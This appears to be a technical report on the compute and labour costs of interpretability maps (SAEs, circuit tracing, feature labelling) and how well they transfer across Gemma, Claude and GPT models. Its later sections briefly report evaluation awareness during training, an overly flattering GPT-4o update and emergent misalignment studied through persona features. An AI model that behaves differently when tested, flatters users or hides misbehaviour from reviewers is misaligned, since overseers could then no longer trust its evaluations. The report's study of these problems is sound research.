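Memory often limits the size of a dictionary. An SAE with 1,048,576 features for Gemma 2 2B has 4.8 billion parameters. Ordinary training stores four 32-bit numbers for each parameter: its value, its gradient (the direction in which to adjust it) and two running averages that the optimiser uses to adjust it. These take up 72 of the 79 gibibytes usable on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU, which leaves too little room for the rest of the calculation.

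The interpretability company Goodfire got around this with low-precision numbers, as chanind-goodfire describes in *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?* Storing the parameters in 16 bits and the optimiser's averages in 8 bits cut memory use by about half. Recalculating intermediate results instead of storing them roughly halved it again. The million-feature SAE could then be trained on one H100, with the language model on the same GPU, and memory use peaked at 56.5 gibibytes.

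That run lasted 200 steps of 4,096 tokens, which is fewer tokens than the SAE had features. It showed that the training fits on the GPU, but not whether it would produce a good dictionary. At the measured 0.78 seconds per step, training on 500 million tokens would take about 27 hours, and training on the 16 billion used for Gemma Scope's million-feature SAEs would take five weeks. Training one such SAE at each of the 2B model's 78 sites in the same time would require 78 GPUs.

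Goodfire tested smaller SAEs on a benchmark of 113 classification tasks, and those with 8-bit averages did as well as those trained in full precision. But their reconstruction error was 23 times higher on the first tokens of a text, where Gemma's activity is unusually strong. Stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that small adjustments are not always lost, reduced that error to about twice the full-precision level and added only 1.6% to the training time.

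Low precision caused a different problem in JumpReLU SAEs, the type used in both Gemma Scope suites. With 8-bit averages, an SAE ended up with 70 active features per token instead of 17, because rounding erased most of the small adjustments to its thresholds. Keeping full precision for the thresholds alone seemed to solve the problem, although chanind-goodfire tested this in only one short run.

These savings reduce the cost of hardware more than they reduce the mapping overhead. Low precision makes each operation faster but doesn't change the number of operations, and recalculating intermediate results adds more. In a direct comparison at 262,144 features, low precision used 45% as much memory and ran 1.4 times as fast. A laboratory with plenty of GPUs would mainly gain speed, while a university group with a single GPU might be able to train a dictionary that it otherwise couldn't.

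### Map lag

The release dates in Google's *Gemma releases* show how long each generation waited for its map.

| Model | Release | Suite | Map lag | Time from release to next generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 27 June 2024 | 31 July 2024 | 34 days | 256 days |
| Gemma 2 2B | 31 July 2024 | 31 July 2024 | None | 222 days |
| Gemma 3 1B to 27B | 10 March 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 284 days | 386 days |
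| Gemma 3 270M | 14 August 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 127 days | 229 days |
| Gemma 4, first four sizes | 31 March 2026 | None found | | |

Some of these dates may be off by a day or two. For example, The Next Web (2026) reported the launch of Gemma 4 on 2 April.

Both suites came out before the next generation of Gemma models, so by this measure both kept pace. But the first covered the newest generation for 222 days, and the second for only 102. Gemma generations also last much longer than the few weeks that may separate frontier releases.

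The lag for Gemma 2 2B was zero only because Google's researchers could work on the model before its public release. Map lag therefore understates how long the mapping took, and an outside group would have had to start later. Why Gemma Scope 2 took so much longer is less clear. It had more models to cover and harder dictionaries to train, but SAEs can be trained in parallel, so compute alone doesn't explain nine months. The technical paper is dated 16 September 2025, three months before the release, but it cites a paper from October, so the suite may not have been finished in September.

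Google added a 12B model to Gemma 4 in June 2026 (Lacombe and Martins, *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*, 2026). Searches found no comparable suite for any Gemma 4 model. In August 2026, Google DeepMind still presented Gemma Scope 2, which covers Gemma 3, as its current suite. A July copy of Google's collections on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, included Gemma 4 but no newer suite. The searches could have missed a smaller release. If there was none by August, the map lag for Gemma 4 had passed four months. Google was still building on Gemma 4 in December, when it launched a model of how cells respond to drugs (ETV Bharat, *Google Introduces CellGemma, A Specialised Open AI Model For Predicting Cellular Responses*, 2026). A Gemma 4 suite could therefore still be useful even if it took as long as the last one.

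## Circuit tracing and feature labelling: the human hours

Training a dictionary is mostly automated, but people still have to work out what its features mean and how they affect one another. The best evidence on how long this takes comes from two papers that Anthropic published on 27 March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. Haiku dated from October 2024, so the map lag was about five months.

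### One prompt, step by step

The introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues wanted to know whether the model first works out that Dallas is in Texas, or has only memorised that Dallas and Austin go together.

They began by replacing the model's MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder of 30 million features, which rebuilds each block's output from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

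ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Here ŷ(ℓ) is the rebuilt output of layer ℓ, a(1) lists the strengths of the features at layer 1, and D(1→ℓ) is the decoder from layer 1 to layer ℓ. With fewer near-duplicate features, a person has shorter paths to read. For a prompt about capital cities, the paths averaged 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer.

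The replacement model often predicts a different next token from the original. For an 18-layer research model with a 10-million-feature transcoder, Ameisen and colleagues found that the most likely next token was the same in 50% of cases. They tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. This measurement did not include Haiku. Haiku's transcoder had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with about 11.5% for the research model, so there is no reason to expect better agreement there.

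To close the gap, the researchers add error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct at each layer and token. They also copy the attention patterns, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token, from the original model's run on the same prompt. The patched replacement then gives exactly the same output as Haiku. This match is guaranteed by construction, so it isn't evidence that the two reach the output the same way.

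With the attention patterns fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum. Each source contributes its own strength times a weight, and these contributions are the arrows of the attribution graph. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "say Austin" feature has three sources:

Texas: 3 × 0.8 = 2.4

say a capital: 2 × 0.5 = 1.0

error node: 0.4

Texas contributes 63% of the 3.8 total, the capital feature 26% and the error node 11%. The graph doesn't show where the error node's 11% came from.

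Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the next step is pruning. Let A be a table of the share of each node's input that comes from each other node, ignoring signs. The influence of one node on another over paths of every length is then:

B = A + A² + A³ + …

In the example, if Texas gets 90% of its own input from Dallas, the influence of Dallas on "say Austin" by that path is 0.9 × 63%, or 57%. With the default settings, pruning keeps the nodes that carry about 80% of the influence on the output. It typically removes nine nodes in ten and all but one in 500 arrows. Ameisen and colleagues show the trade-off on a prompt that asks for an acronym:

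| Pruning threshold | Nodes left to read | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score is the share of input to the important nodes that comes from features rather than errors, with pruned nodes counted as errors. Reading 236 nodes instead of 55 would raise the score by 17 points.

The work is automatic up to this point. A researcher then looks at the text that activates each remaining feature, labels the feature, and groups features with similar roles. Anthropic's team tried to automate the grouping by clustering, but no method covered all the groupings they needed. They call the manual step "labor-intensive". They sometimes started from automated labels, but generally found human ones more reliable.

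For the Dallas prompt, the grouped graph showed both suspected mechanisms. Dallas features activated Texas features, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also showed a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

Finally, the researchers tested the graph on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

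In such tests, setting a feature to zero is often not enough, and researchers have to set it to a negative multiple of its normal strength. In the invented example, if "say Austin" has a threshold of 1, setting Texas to zero leaves an input of 1.4, so "say Austin" stays active. Setting Texas to −3 lowers the input to −1.0 and switches "say Austin" off. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism, so the rest keeps working when those features are suppressed.

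The change in the model's output from Austin to Sacramento is stronger evidence for the graph than the weakening of the Texas features. One feature's direct effect on the next will almost certainly match the graph, because the test uses the same weights as the graph. Only later effects, especially on the model's output, can prove the graph wrong. Over 20 prompts, the influence the graphs predicted between pairs of features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. In a separate test of the whole replacement model, its response one layer after a disturbance was similar to the original model's, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

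### The cost of the transcoder

Ameisen and colleagues estimate the compute needed to train transcoders for Google DeepMind's Gemma 2 models. A transcoder with 2 million features for the 2B model, trained on a billion tokens, would take about 210 hours on a single H100 GPU. One with 5 million features for the 9B model, trained on 3 billion tokens, would take 3,844 hours, or 6.9 × 10²¹ operations, which is 1.6% of the compute used to train the 9B model.

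Haiku's transcoder had six times as many features as that one and was trained on about 16 billion tokens. Compute grows in proportion to both, so at those settings a transcoder for Gemma 2 9B would take 32 times as much compute, or about 123,000 H100-hours, for a mapping overhead of about 50%. Haiku's real overhead is unknown because Anthropic has not published the model's size. The team also had not yet used the sparse kernels that later saved Google much of this compute.

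For a small model, researchers' time soon costs more than the GPUs. At an assumed $3 an hour, the 3,844 GPU-hours for Gemma 2 9B cost about $11,500. At an assumed $100 an hour, a researcher who spends one to two hours on each graph costs as much after 58 to 115 graphs.

Research groups can share a transcoder once it has been trained, but somebody still has to read each new attribution graph. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that makes these graphs for popular open models, with an interface hosted by Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features. According to Neuronpedia, researchers from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Goodfire, Google DeepMind and Decode have since replicated and extended the method.

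### Hours for a thousand prompts and for a million

According to Lindsey and colleagues, when the method works, a trained researcher can spot the key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours. Testing by intervention can take longer. In its public summary, Anthropic estimated that the analysis takes a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words.

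Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Researchers chose these prompts rather than sampling them randomly from what users type, so the success rate in real use could be quite different.

The labour comes to:

| Task | 1,000 prompts | 1 million prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Read one graph for each prompt | 0.5 to 1 person-year | 500 to 1,000 person-years |
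| Get a satisfying explanation of that many prompts, if three graphs in four fail | 2 to 4 person-years | 2,000 to 4,000 person-years |
| Read a graph for every token of a 300-token answer | 150 to 300 person-years | 150,000 to 300,000 person-years |

In the middle row, a failed graph is assumed to take as long as a successful one. If researchers gave up on each failure after ten minutes, a thousand explanations would take only 0.75 to 1.25 person-years. The last row is also too high because the graphs for neighbouring tokens must have a lot in common, and nobody would read each one from scratch. None of the rows includes time for validation.

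A small team could therefore explain a thousand prompts. Explaining a million would take about as much labour as the 3,700 person-years needed to proofread a whole mouse brain at the speed reported for PATHFINDER. Unlike the proofreading, this work would not produce a complete map.

### Why the graphs don't add up to a map

A graph shows only what was active on one prompt. Haiku's transcoder had an average of 235 active features per token. The Dallas prompt is about ten tokens long, so it activated at most about 2,350 different features, or 0.008% of the dictionary, and pruning removed most of those. Covering all 30 million features would take at least about 13,000 prompts of this length, and in practice many more, because common features recur and rare ones may not appear once in millions of tokens.

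Results from one prompt are also hard to apply to another. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each "say during" feature covered only some of the contexts, and the features became more specialised as the transcoder grew. A larger transcoder can therefore make it harder to recognise the same mechanism in another prompt. Lindsey and colleagues had a similar difficulty with poems. In about half the poems they examined, they found features for a planned rhyme that were active before Haiku began the line. In the others, Haiku may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked the features.

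These graphs miss some computations almost entirely. The method copies the attention patterns from the original model, so it can't explain why the model attended to one token and not another. When asked a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, Haiku picks 1945. The graph shows that it answered "B" because B was marked as the correct option, but not how the model determined that B was correct. In another case, the model refused a request for malicious code in scrambled spelling. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its origin.

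A real equivalent of a connectome would list the connections between features for all prompts. Ameisen and colleagues also call this a connectome, and a transcoder supplies such a list, since the weight between two features in the residual stream doesn't depend on the prompt. But millions of features share that stream, so all of them are connected to some degree, and thirty million features form 4.5 × 10¹⁴ pairs. Many pairs have large weights but are never active together, which suggests that their connection has no effect on what the model does.

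The team could filter out much of this interference by weighting each connection by how often its two features are active together, but this also hides connections through which one feature keeps another inactive. Looking at a single task worked better. On the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, most connections between the active features made sense. For instance, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 promoted answers ending in 5. The interactive map of this task for the 18-layer model has 2,931 features, or 0.03% of the dictionary if the team used its largest dictionary.

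Lindsey and colleagues conclude that if their method found nothing wrong with a model, that would be only very modest evidence that the model is safe, because the method could easily have missed a problem.

### What a label costs

AI has taken over labelling more fully than any other part of the work. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to describe what activates each neuron of GPT-2. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activity on other text from the description alone, and the description's score was the correlation between predicted and real activity.

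OpenAI published GPT-4's descriptions of all 307,200 neurons, but only a little over 1,000 (about 0.3%) scored 0.8 or more. Its descriptions were also worse than those written by people. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions more strictly, by checking whether each neuron was active on all the texts that fitted its description and no others, and whether changing the neuron had the effect the description implied. Even the descriptions GPT-4 was most confident in had high error rates, and changing the neurons had little or none of the implied effect.

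The polysemantic neurons were part of the problem. SAE features are easier to describe, but there are far more of them, so the price per label matters. In July 2024 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that labelling and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000. Most of the saving came from the scoring. The scoring model only has to pick out the passages on which the feature is active (detection) or those with the right words highlighted (fuzzing), rather than predict the activity at every token.

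Later that year Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, estimated that writing a million labels would cost $200. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports that labelling 540 features cost $5 and scoring the labels cost $45.

| Estimate or project | Labelling, per 1,000 features | Scoring, per 1,000 features |
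|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI, GPT-4o mini | $0.16 | $0.13 |
| EleutherAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $3.40 | $2.54 |
| EleutherAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the older scoring method | $3.40 | $96 |
| Paulo and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B | $0.20 | |
| The 540 language-specific features | $9.30 | $83 |

The scoring costs differ largely because the projects tested different numbers of passages per feature. EleutherAI's prices of $0.13 and $2.54 per thousand features each cover one request per feature, with five test passages. The 540-feature project used 100 passages for detection and another 100 for fuzzing, which would take 40 such requests per feature. At EleutherAI's Claude price, that comes to $102 per thousand features, close to the $83 reported. Checking a label this carefully costs about nine times as much as generating it.

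Labelling a dictionary of 30 million features, like Haiku's, would cost $6,000 at the rate given by Paulo and colleagues. Labelling and scoring all the features at the rates of the 540-feature project would cost $2.8 million. Many projects avoid this expense by scoring only a sample. *DLM-Scope* (2026), a set of SAEs for another type of language model, evaluates up to 1,000 features per SAE, with GPT-4o mini as the judge.

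### How good the labels are

EleutherAI concluded that AI labels are similar to human ones, but in its comparison one researcher labelled only 35 features by hand, while each AI model labelled 350. EleutherAI's own checks also found weaknesses in the scores. In the fuzzing test, the scoring model was very bad at recognising passages with the wrong words highlighted. When a model wrote new sentences to fit each label, for a significant fraction of labels none of the sentences activated the feature.

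A high score can also mislead because features are rare. Paulo and colleagues note that a typical feature is active in less than 0.01% of contexts, whereas a scoring test usually has a large share of active examples. A label would score 90% if it let a judge recognise 90% of active passages and 90% of inactive ones. But if the feature is active in one passage out of 10,000, a million passages contain only 100 active ones. The judge would find 90 of them and wrongly select about 100,000 others, so fewer than one in a thousand of the selected passages would contain the feature.

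Some features are so rare that there are few examples to label them from. In the Gemma Scope dictionaries with 131,072 features for the 9B model, an average of 30% of features per layer were active fewer than 200 times in a sample of 10 million tokens. That fell to 15% with text closer to the dictionaries' training data. Other features are active often but have no simple trigger. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words related to reputation, and its description in terms of input text scored only 0.6 on detection. They therefore propose scoring such features by whether a person or model could guess the label from the text produced when the feature is strengthened.

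Larger dictionaries may need better labels. *FADE* (2025), a framework for evaluating feature descriptions, found that descriptions fitted less well in larger SAEs. Feature splitting may explain this, since a slightly inaccurate description that is good enough for a broad feature can miss a narrow one. But more capable models wrote better descriptions by nearly every measure.

Human labels aren't a perfect standard either. Ameisen and colleagues could check every feature against all possible inputs only in arithmetic, and there they found they had made numerous mistakes. In one case, they mislabelled the feature for 6 plus 9 as one for any sum ending in 5, because a 5 so often came next in the example texts. They expect labelling to be even harder for concepts such as the many kinds of refusal.

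### Agents that test their own labels

An ordinary labelling system reads some examples and writes one description. Newer systems use AI agents that can run experiments. *SAGE* (2025) describes an agent that proposes several explanations for a feature, tests each on the SAE and revises them according to the results. This should help with features that respond to several patterns, since a single description tends to miss some of them.

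*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) divides the work on Gemma 2 2B between two agents. FeatureFinder looks for features, and FeatureExplainer generates, refines and ranks hypotheses about them by writing and running code. This comes close to the long-term goal OpenAI stated in 2023 of having models form and test hypotheses as a human researcher would.

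Both systems explain single features. Tracing a circuit also involves deciding which features belong together, which paths matter and which intervention would show that the explanation is wrong. In a convincing comparison, agents and trained researchers would receive the same unlabelled graphs and predict the results of interventions they had not seen, and the study would record how long each took. It should include prompts on which the method fails, because an agent that produces a plausible explanation for every graph would be worse than a researcher who gives up on three out of four.

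### Whether AI labour can keep up

The hopeful argument is that the supply of labour grows along with the systems under study. When OpenAI introduced automated labelling, it wrote that the approach "scales with the pace of AI development", because better models would give better explanations. A laboratory can run thousands of copies of a new model overnight, whereas training a person to read attribution graphs takes time. If AI work also keeps getting cheaper, a larger dictionary need not cost more to label than the last one.

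There is some evidence for this. More capable models have written better labels since 2023, and the cheaper scoring methods cut costs by more than a factor of ten within about a year. According to Anthropic's own index, published in September 2026, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. But Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings, and the index covers AI research and development in general, not interpretability specifically, so it can't show how much of the work of reading graphs Claude has taken over.

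The main reply is that somebody has to check the explanations, and each check does not automatically get quicker as the number of explanations grows. Suppose a graph takes a researcher two hours, and an agent takes over everything except a 15-minute review. Output per researcher rises eightfold, but a million graphs still need 125 person-years of review. Even a perfect agent wouldn't reduce that figure unless people trusted it enough to review less.

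Errors also accumulate when an explanation has several parts. If each label is right 90% of the time and mistakes are independent, a chain of five labels is entirely right only 59% of the time. Ameisen and colleagues found that imperfect labels were good enough to reveal a lot of structure, so a single mistake need not make a graph useless, but it could still invalidate the one conclusion that a safety researcher cares about.

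People could review a random sample of labels. If each label takes five minutes to check, 1,000 labels would take 83 hours, and a sample of that size is enough to estimate the error rate of a whole dictionary to within about three percentage points. Random samples are good for comparing labelling systems, but they do not show which of the remaining labels are wrong, and they are poor at finding rare problems. If one graph in 10,000 contained a dangerous mechanism, a random sample of 1,000 graphs would have about a 10% chance of including at least one.

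AI can do some of the checking too. A second model that only reads the first one's explanation adds little if both tend to make the same mistakes, and a closely related model is an awkward judge when the worry is that a model might deceive people. Interventions are a better basis for automation. An agent can predict that replacing the Texas features with California ones will change the answer to Sacramento, run the test, and record whether it did, and the result doesn't depend on a model judging the explanation. Such tests can confirm the parts of a mechanism that someone thought to test, but they are much weaker evidence that the graph includes everything important.

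## Successive model releases, and whether a map carries over

A map of a language model starts to lose value when the developer replaces the model, which happens sooner when releases are frequent. The map keeps more of its value the better it fits the new model.

### Growth and replacement

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard by the research group Epoch AI. The 90% interval is fourfold to sixfold. Training costs have grown more slowly, 3.5-fold a year, partly because chip performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023.

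A mapping team with a fixed budget falls behind quickly at these rates. Each year it can buy 1.49 times as much compute, while the model it has to map took five times as much to train. Its mapping overhead is therefore multiplied by:

1.49 / 5 = 0.30

After two years, the overhead falls to 9% of its starting value. To keep it constant, the team would have to increase its budget about 3.4-fold a year, nearly as fast as the cost of training grows.

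Training one large SAE at every site of Gemma 3 27B took an estimated 1.5% of the compute used to train the model itself. xAI's Grok 4 had the largest training run known to Epoch AI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The same share of Grok 4's training compute would be 7.5 × 10²⁴ operations, about 17 times what it took to train Gemma 2 9B.

Developers mostly keep the parameter counts of frontier models secret, and training compute is only a rough guide to them, because a fivefold yearly increase in compute can come from longer training as well as from more parameters. If parameters and training text grew by the same factor, parameters would grow about 2.2-fold a year (the square root of five).

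Models also lose the lead sooner than they used to. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports on which models have led Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. GPT-4 led for about a year, and the next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. Between February 2024 and June 2026 the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

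A model can stay in service after losing first place, though, so seven weeks is too strict a deadline for a map. A fairer deadline is the release of the developer's next model in the same line. In 2026 Anthropic released five models in 16 weeks: Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, Opus 5 on 24 July, Fable 5.1 on 1 September, Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September. But Fable 5 had 84 days before its successor, and Opus 5 had 60. With a lag of 11 weeks, as for Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, a map of Fable 5 would have appeared a week before Fable 5.1, and a map of Opus 5 would have appeared 17 days after Opus 5.5. With a lag of five months, as for Claude 3.5 Haiku's attribution graphs, both maps would have been too late.

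### Interpretability before release

A developer's own researchers can start studying a model before its release. Some of this work appears in system cards, the reports on testing that developers publish with their models. According to *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026), Anthropic used interpretability to track how signs of evaluation awareness (the model recognising that it is being tested) emerged during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

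In model diffing, researchers compare the internals of two models, or of one model at two stages of training, and examine only what has changed, much as programmers review the changes between two versions of a program. This suits a short deadline because it doesn't require a complete map. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest, as a hypothetical example, that diffing could have caught, before its release, the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o overly flattering. Someone would still have had to pick out the relevant change from all the others.

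Diffing is also limited by what the earlier version's map contains. If researchers don't understand a behaviour that both versions share, a list of differences won't explain it.

### Two maps of the same model

Maps of two models might disagree because the mapping method is unreliable. To see how much of the disagreement this could explain, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained several SAEs on the same model and text in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They changed only the seed, which sets the random numbers that training starts from.

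They matched the features of the two SAEs one to one, choosing the pairs to maximize the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A feature counted as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

By this test, two 131,000-feature SAEs trained on an MLP block of Meta's Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. Smaller SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, a small research model, shared 42%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each had no match in any of the other eight.

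Many of the unmatched features were meaningful. For example, one SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its closest partner in the other SAE responded to fragments of longer words. Agreement rose with longer training but fell as dictionaries grew, which is discouraging for mapping a frontier model with a very large dictionary. Standard SAEs agreed more than Top-k ones, and earlier studies had found agreement above 90% for small standard SAEs on GPT-2.

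More training text makes features more repeatable, but an SAE can score well on reconstruction with too little text to make its features repeatable. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of features closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Yet after 5 million tokens the SAE reconstructed the model's activity only modestly worse than the reference did, and after 50 million it did almost as well.

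The mismatch may be less serious than it appears. According to Ghosh and colleagues, Gerasimov and co-workers found that the features that change with the seed contribute little to reconstruction and lie within the same small regions of the activity space each time. Two SAEs may therefore capture much the same information but divide it up differently, like two maps of a country with different district boundaries. If so, both still describe the model's activity well, but a feature labelled in one dictionary may have no counterpart in the other.

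A laboratory that trained a new dictionary from scratch for each release might therefore have to relabel most of it, even if the model had hardly changed. Starting from the old dictionary would avoid some of that work. Using the same seed may also help, and Google DeepMind's researchers told Paulo and Belrose that they had used the same seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope.

### A fine-tuned successor

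Pretraining produces a base model, which developers then fine-tune, for example to answer questions as a chat assistant. Fine-tuning typically takes far less compute than pretraining, which is a reason to expect much of the base model's map to remain valid.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, tested this on Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They ran the same kind of substitution test that OpenAI had used on GPT-4, at one middle layer of the chat model. An SAE trained on the base model did almost as well as one trained on the chat model. The results were similar for a small Qwen model.

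The base SAEs did fail on the fewer than 1% of tokens with unusually strong activity, such as the marker at the start of a text, and on the first-generation Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much during fine-tuning. *Do sparse autoencoders (SAEs) transfer* also reports good transfer for Mistral-7B and a significant drop for that Gemma model. But when Google DeepMind tried its base-model SAEs on 1,024 responses from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, they did nearly as well as SAEs trained on that version. Researchers therefore have to check whether a map transfers for each model, even within one family.

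Updating a dictionary can take far less data than training a new one. Kissane and colleagues trained their SAE for the Mistral base model on another 5 million tokens of the chat model's activity, and it reconstructed that activity about as well as an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens. They did not check whether the updated features were as easy to interpret, which is worth doing before anyone relies on this method.

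OpenAI has used a base model's dictionary in this way on GPT-4o, one of its main models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examines how fine-tuning on a narrow task can make a model misbehave much more broadly. For this study, OpenAI trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the GPT-4o base model, then applied it to conversations with several fine-tuned versions. Sharing one dictionary avoids training a new one for each version, and it also means that a change in a feature's activity can't come from a difference between two dictionaries.

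The old map may be least accurate for the behaviour that fine-tuning adds. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares Gemma Scope SAEs with copies trained further on chat data. Both led to similar prediction losses in the chat model. But the original SAE's reconstruction of the direction associated with refusing a request had a cosine similarity of 0.86 to the true direction (an error of about 31 degrees), while the updated SAE's had 0.98 (about 11 degrees). Refusals are a small part of what a chat model does, so a poor map of them barely affects the average loss.

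### Counting what fine-tuning changed

To compare the features of two models, such as a base model and its chat version, researchers can train one crosscoder on both. Each feature in the crosscoder's dictionary has one activation strength on a given token but two decoder directions, one for each model. If a feature exists only in the chat model, its decoder direction for the base model should shrink to zero.

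Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, did this for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They scored each feature by the lengths of its two decoder directions, written here as c for chat and b for base:

score = ½ × (1 + (c − b) / max(c, b))

A feature whose base and chat directions are equally long scores 0.5, and one with no base direction scores 1. The team called a feature shared if it scored between 0.4 and 0.6, so its shorter direction was at least 80% as long as the other. A chat-only feature had to score at least 0.9, so its base direction was at most 20% as long as its chat direction.

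Of the 73,728 features, 62,373 (85%) were shared, 134 were chat-only and 5 were base-only. The rest fell in between. The chat-only features included ones for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, and different reasons to refuse a request.

The 85% figure probably overestimates how much of the map survives, because two directions can have the same length but point different ways. Among the shared features, 61% had a cosine similarity above 0.9 between the two models. By this stricter measure, about 52% of the dictionary carries over nearly unchanged.

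The count of new features also depends heavily on the training method. An earlier type of crosscoder, which penalises the strength of features as a standard SAE does, found 3,176 chat-only features in the same pair of models. Minder and colleagues showed that the base model also had 67% of them. The earlier method's count of features added by fine-tuning was about 24 times the later count.

If the short list were complete, it would save a lot of work. At five minutes per feature, a person could check its 134 features in about 11 hours, while checking the whole dictionary would take about three person-years. Minder and colleagues estimate that all their experiments would take about 180 hours on an H100 GPU, which would cost $540 at the $3 an hour assumed earlier for circuit tracing.

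But the list isn't complete. To try to reproduce the chat model's activity, the researchers added the differences the crosscoder had found at every feature to the base model's activity, then ran the result through the rest of the chat model. This closed only 59% of the gap between the two models' predictions over whole responses. The activity that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct contained at least as much information about the chat model's behaviour as the crosscoder's features did.

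A crosscoder can also miss a change in how the model uses a feature. Minder and colleagues found no exclusive features in a model fine-tuned on medical text or in one trained further on reasoning problems by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Both models surely changed, but the training may mostly have altered when existing features become active, and the method can't distinguish such a shift from a newly learned feature. An old label could still describe a feature correctly even though the model now uses that feature for something else.

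These were small models, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the researchers examined only middle layers. The case for reuse also assumes light fine-tuning. If a developer uses a much larger share of its compute after pretraining, the chat model may differ more from its base model than these did.

A map carries over more easily to a pruned version of the same model, in which developers have set some of the weights to zero to make it cheaper to run. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applies existing Gemma Scope SAEs to pruned models. Removing half the weights of Gemma 3 1B with a method called Wanda raised the unexplained variance only from 1.1% to 2.4%. A cruder method, removing the smallest weights, raised it to 7.7% and cut the average number of active features from 11.4 to 4.5.

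### A newly pretrained successor

A developer who pretrains a new model starts from new random weights. The model may learn many of the same concepts as the old one, but it will represent them with different directions, and its activity may have more dimensions. Researchers therefore can't apply the old dictionary to the new activity without a translation between the two.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, learned such translations between smaller and larger models of the same family. They ran the same text through both and fitted two simple maps, one from the large model's activity down to the small model's and one back up:

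small ≈ P↓ × large + q↓

large ≈ P↑ × small + q↑

P↓ and P↑ are tables of learned numbers, and q↓ and q↑ are offsets. To use the small model's SAE on the large one, they translate the activity down, encode and decode it as usual, and translate the result back up. Each step before and after the ReLU is linear apart from the offsets, so the whole procedure is equivalent to a new SAE with the encoder and decoder:

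E′ = E P↓

D′ = P↑ D

The offsets change in a similar way. No new dictionary training is needed, but the result is poor. Moving from Gemma 2 2B to 9B raised the unexplained variance from 21% to 42%. One reason is that the translated features can span only as many dimensions as the small model has. Gemma 2 2B's activity has 2,304 dimensions and the 9B model's has 3,584, so more than a third of the larger space is out of reach.

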